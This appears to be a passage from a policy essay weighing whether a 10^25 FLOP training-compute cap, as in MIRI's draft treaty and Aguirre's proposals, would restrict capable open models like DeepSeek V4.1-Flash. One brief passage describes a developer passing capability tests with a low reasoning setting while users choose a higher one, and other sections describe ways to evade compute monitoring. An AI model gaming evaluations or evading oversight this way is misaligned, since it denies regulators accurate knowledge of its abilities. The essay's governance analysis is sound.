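Among research methods that needed appreciable compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP in 2028. At that pace the median would reach 10^25 in 2030 or 2031. Until then, a limit of 10^25 FLOP on each run would not restrict the typical experiment. It would also be far looser than the caps Barnett considered, which limit the total compute a researcher or company uses over a period.

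The study underestimates the compute that research requires because it leaves out failed experiments, post-training methods, anything invented inside closed companies and, often, later tests of whether a method works in large models. The last omission matters less here, because developers under a cap would not need to know whether a method works above 10^25 FLOP. Barnett also suggests that scarce compute could lead researchers towards methods that suit smaller models, which a cap would still permit.

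A cap would probably slow progress below 10^25 FLOP somewhat, but there is little reason to think it would stop that progress. A single discovery could erase much of the delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the slower historical rate.

No known law of nature requires more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model with the most worrying abilities. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts a person's lifetime learning at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. That figure depends on a very uncertain conversion from brain activity to FLOP, and it omits whatever evolution built in beforehand. MIRI's staff admit that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and they call even their own limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble.

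### What people could still use

The third claim is the easiest to defend. Models trained with under 10^25 FLOP score close to the best models on software, office work and competition mathematics, and they usually cost much less than closed models. They are weaker at factual recall and long, difficult tasks.

How much users would lose also depends on whether they could keep existing models. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, people would keep the larger models they already have and lose only future ones, while a law that withdrew existing models would take away much more. The draft would also let the treaty body make exceptions, even above the limit, for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

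However, good evidence for the third claim often counts against the fourth. A model that is useful because it can run a long software project unaided isn't what cap advocates usually mean by a tool.

### Tools and agents

Developers now train and market models trained with under 10^25 FLOP as agents. Moonshot subtitled its Kimi K2 report "Open Agentic Intelligence". DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work from the command line and to lead other agents, and the model beats Claude Opus 5 on a test of office workflows.

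Aguirre gives definitions that make it possible to check how tool-like such a model is. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he sorts AI systems by three properties:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so.
- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained it for.
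- Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks it does best.

He counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality. V4.1-Flash appears strong in all three, which would put it in the highest tier he would allow. Its developer would need an approved safety plan before training and a guarantee of bounded risk before release.

Aguirre's compute cap would play no part in that, since V4.1-Flash used less than 1/200 of the cap's 10^27 FLOP. His scheme would depend on its other rules. One of these would make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, but would exempt models below a compute line at least ten times lower than the cap. If legislators set that line at 10^26 FLOP, V4.1-Flash would be exempt from strict liability based on its compute alone.

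Compute is a poor way to separate tools from agents because developers add much of the agency late in training and with little compute. Post-training gave V4.1-Flash its lead over V4-Pro on long command-line tasks. DeepSeek turned V3's base model into the reasoning model R1 with about 46,000 chip-hours, or roughly 6×10^22 FLOP even if the chips ran as fast as they did when training V3. That is below the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow for post-training an existing model, though inspectors would still have to approve the run and its methods.

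The best argument that the permitted models are safe is that equally capable models have already been in public use. The US government's testers rated V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which had been public for eight months without causing a catastrophe. MIRI's staff, who worry about AI more than most, also said that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned them.

This argument is weaker for open weights. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Aguirre recommends assuming that users will remove any safeguard they can. *The Closing Window*, a later paper by Barnett, also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to do great harm, or to help build a system that would. By that standard, testing only the released version isn't enough. And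 since models under the cap keep getting more capable, a finding that today's permitted models are safe would soon be out of date.

### Finding a 10^25 FLOP run

At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, its 2,048 H800s would take about 165 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume nearly three times that speed, with H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak. The H800 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed. The table shows how long a run would take at each speed and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of that size.

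| Chips | Ease of finding them | Time to 10^25 FLOP at V3's speed | Time at MIRI's assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 34 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 338 days | 117 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 9 years | 3 years |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 58 years | 20 years |

A developer would need about 320 to 930 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year. That is less than half of DeepSeek's cluster, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could find a cluster that small. A cap at 10^25 is still much easier to enforce than one at 10^24, which 1,000 chips could break in 12 to 34 days. Arms control has a precedent for banning only what inspectors can see. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

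Inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips can legally use them to answer users' questions. If the owner diverted one chip in a hundred to a secret training run, that run would pass 10^25 FLOP within a year.

The two proposals differ on how hard that is. *Keep the Future Human* relies on controls built into the chips. Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the security features for a first version, which could report the arithmetic they do, block connections to unapproved chips and shut them down when a licence runs out. Verification would then involve only a few large companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for rival states to trust, and want inspectors to have continuing physical access. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based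 controls able to resist a capable state. That estimate seems safer to plan on, because a government that fears losing an arms race has much more reason to cheat than a company that might lose its licence.

A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. At MIRI's assumed speed, twenty clusters of 16 H100s, with chips worth about $10 million in total, would reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. The draft treaty forbids linking clusters this way, but each cluster would look legal on its own. DeepSeek couldn't have trained V3 like that with the methods it used, because its machines exchanged data at 400 gigabits per second for each chip. The treaty treats machines with links faster than 25 gigabits per second as one cluster, so an evader would need methods that require much less communication.

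*The Closing Window* suggests several responses if such methods mature, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. A memory limit would most constrain sparse models, the design that does best under a FLOP limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough to run V3 at one byte per parameter, but training it in the usual way takes several times as much.

Developers cannot get around MIRI's rule by using low-precision arithmetic. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation still counts as one.

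All of this assumes that the main powers agree. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

### A lower cap, or one that falls

If a cap of 10^25 FLOP permits too much, the obvious remedy is to lower it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would add about two years to the delay if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold, and less than seven months if it falls sixtyfold. The table shows what each cap would have allowed, based on pre-training compute. The figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, comes from Scher and colleagues.

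| Model | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Legal at 10^25? | Legal at 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7, before omissions | Doubtful | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 | Yes | No |
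| A.X K2 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The cap would rule out every model that looks close to the frontier in this comparison, including the one SK Telecom built with a national allocation of 512 chips. It would still allow fairly capable models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose base version performs about as well as that of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest open models of 2024. Developers could also scale down their training plans to fit under the cap. V4-Flash would be legal if DeepSeek had stopped training it after 12.8 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

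The lower cap would cost more to enforce and would also prevent more legitimate use. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford, so inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

A cap could instead start at 10^25 FLOP and fall each year to offset better training methods, which both proposals allow. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. It is hard to decide how fast the cap should fall, because estimates of the yearly drop in the compute needed for a given capability vary so much that they imply very different caps.

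| Time since the cap began | Cap if compute needs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.3×10^24 | 10^24 | 1.7×10^23 |
| 2 years | 1.1×10^24 | 10^23 | 2.8×10^21 |
| 3 years | 3.7×10^23 | 10^22 | 4.6×10^19 |
| Time until 16 H100s could break it within a year | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |

At the fastest rate, the limit after three years would be about what the transformer's inventors used for their experiments in 2017, which no government would enforce. Even at the slowest rate, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could break the limit in under three years. A falling cap therefore requires monitoring smaller and smaller machines, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be undesirable even if it were possible. The cap could fall more slowly if it slowed progress itself, which is one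 reason they pair it with limits on research.

### Limits on research

MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or compliance harder to verify. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting compute alone would leave half of AI progress untouched.

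Barnett's data support the last point, since many useful methods took little compute to develop. But a ban would have severe drawbacks. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so a ban would have to cover ordinary scientific papers, and it would do nothing about those already published. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that few governments monitor this kind of research, largely because of political and practical obstacles. It would also be hard to prove that a rival state had no secret programme. If AI systems come to do the research, tracking human researchers won't be enough.

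### Testing models and limiting their use

Testing tries to measure a model's abilities directly, whereas a compute cap only approximates them. MIRI's staff would prefer testing in principle, but object that a model's abilities can't be measured until it has been trained, which may be too late. Their own draft partly answers this objection. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would let the technical body ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if one looked worrying. A law with a cap at 10^25 FLOP could apply the same rule to every large run below the cap.

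A law that limits capability would have to say how thoroughly testers should look for a model's abilities. A model like V4.1-Flash does much better on some problems when it reasons for longer, so a developer could stay under a capability limit in testing by using a low reasoning setting, and users could then choose a higher one. Testers also miss abilities that better prompting or fine-tuning would bring out.

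Limiting use is difficult because running these models takes little hardware. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. V4.1-Flash could generate about three billion tokens a second within it, so the ceiling would affect only vast systems, not one agent or even thousands. Finer control would require checking what individual clusters run, which is feasible in large commercial data centres. But the clusters that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored have enough memory to run V3, so anyone who could afford half a million dollars' worth of chips could use an open model without being monitored. *The Closing Window* concludes from this that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing it afterwards.

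### Counting more than the final run

Lawmakers could also keep the 10^25 FLOP cap but change what counts towards it. *Keep the Future Human* proposes adding a teacher model's training compute to the total for any model distilled from it, which the European Commission's guidelines don't do. Llama 4 Scout would then exceed the cap because of its teacher's compute.

Read literally, the rule goes much further, because Aguirre counts every earlier computation that could have changed a model's output, stopping only where a person significantly changed the material. Much of the web now contains text written by large models. A developer who trained on an ordinary collection of web pages might have to add the compute of every model whose output it included, and could never work out the total. A version that covered only deliberate distillation would be workable, but inspectors would have to prove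 intent, and the dispute over Claude's outputs and Kimi K3 shows how hard it is even to establish the facts.

Another option is to regulate companies rather than individual models. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggests that duties could begin once a developer's yearly spending on research or compute passes a certain amount. DeepSeek may well have used more than 10^25 FLOP on the whole V3 project, including experiments, so a company-wide count could have covered it when a per-model count didn't. A company-wide threshold is better suited to triggering duties than to a ban, because a cap would restrict developers that run many small, harmless experiments, while a newcomer that copied a finished recipe could still stay under it.

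### What governments have done about models below the line

Governments have so far responded to these models mostly by testing them, as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute did with V4-Pro. Neither body licenses models, and neither used training compute to decide which ones to test.

The European Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in its July 2025 guidelines, seven months after V3 came out, and left capable models below the threshold to case-by-case designation. A lower threshold would have covered V3, but it would also have put duties on many weaker models.

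Designation suits the problem better than any compute figure because it depends on what a model can do. There was already a case for designating V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, on nearly every test that DeepSeek reported. The provider of a model like V4-Flash could object that it trails the most advanced models, and could repeat that objection every year as long as the frontier kept moving. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it would treat such a case.
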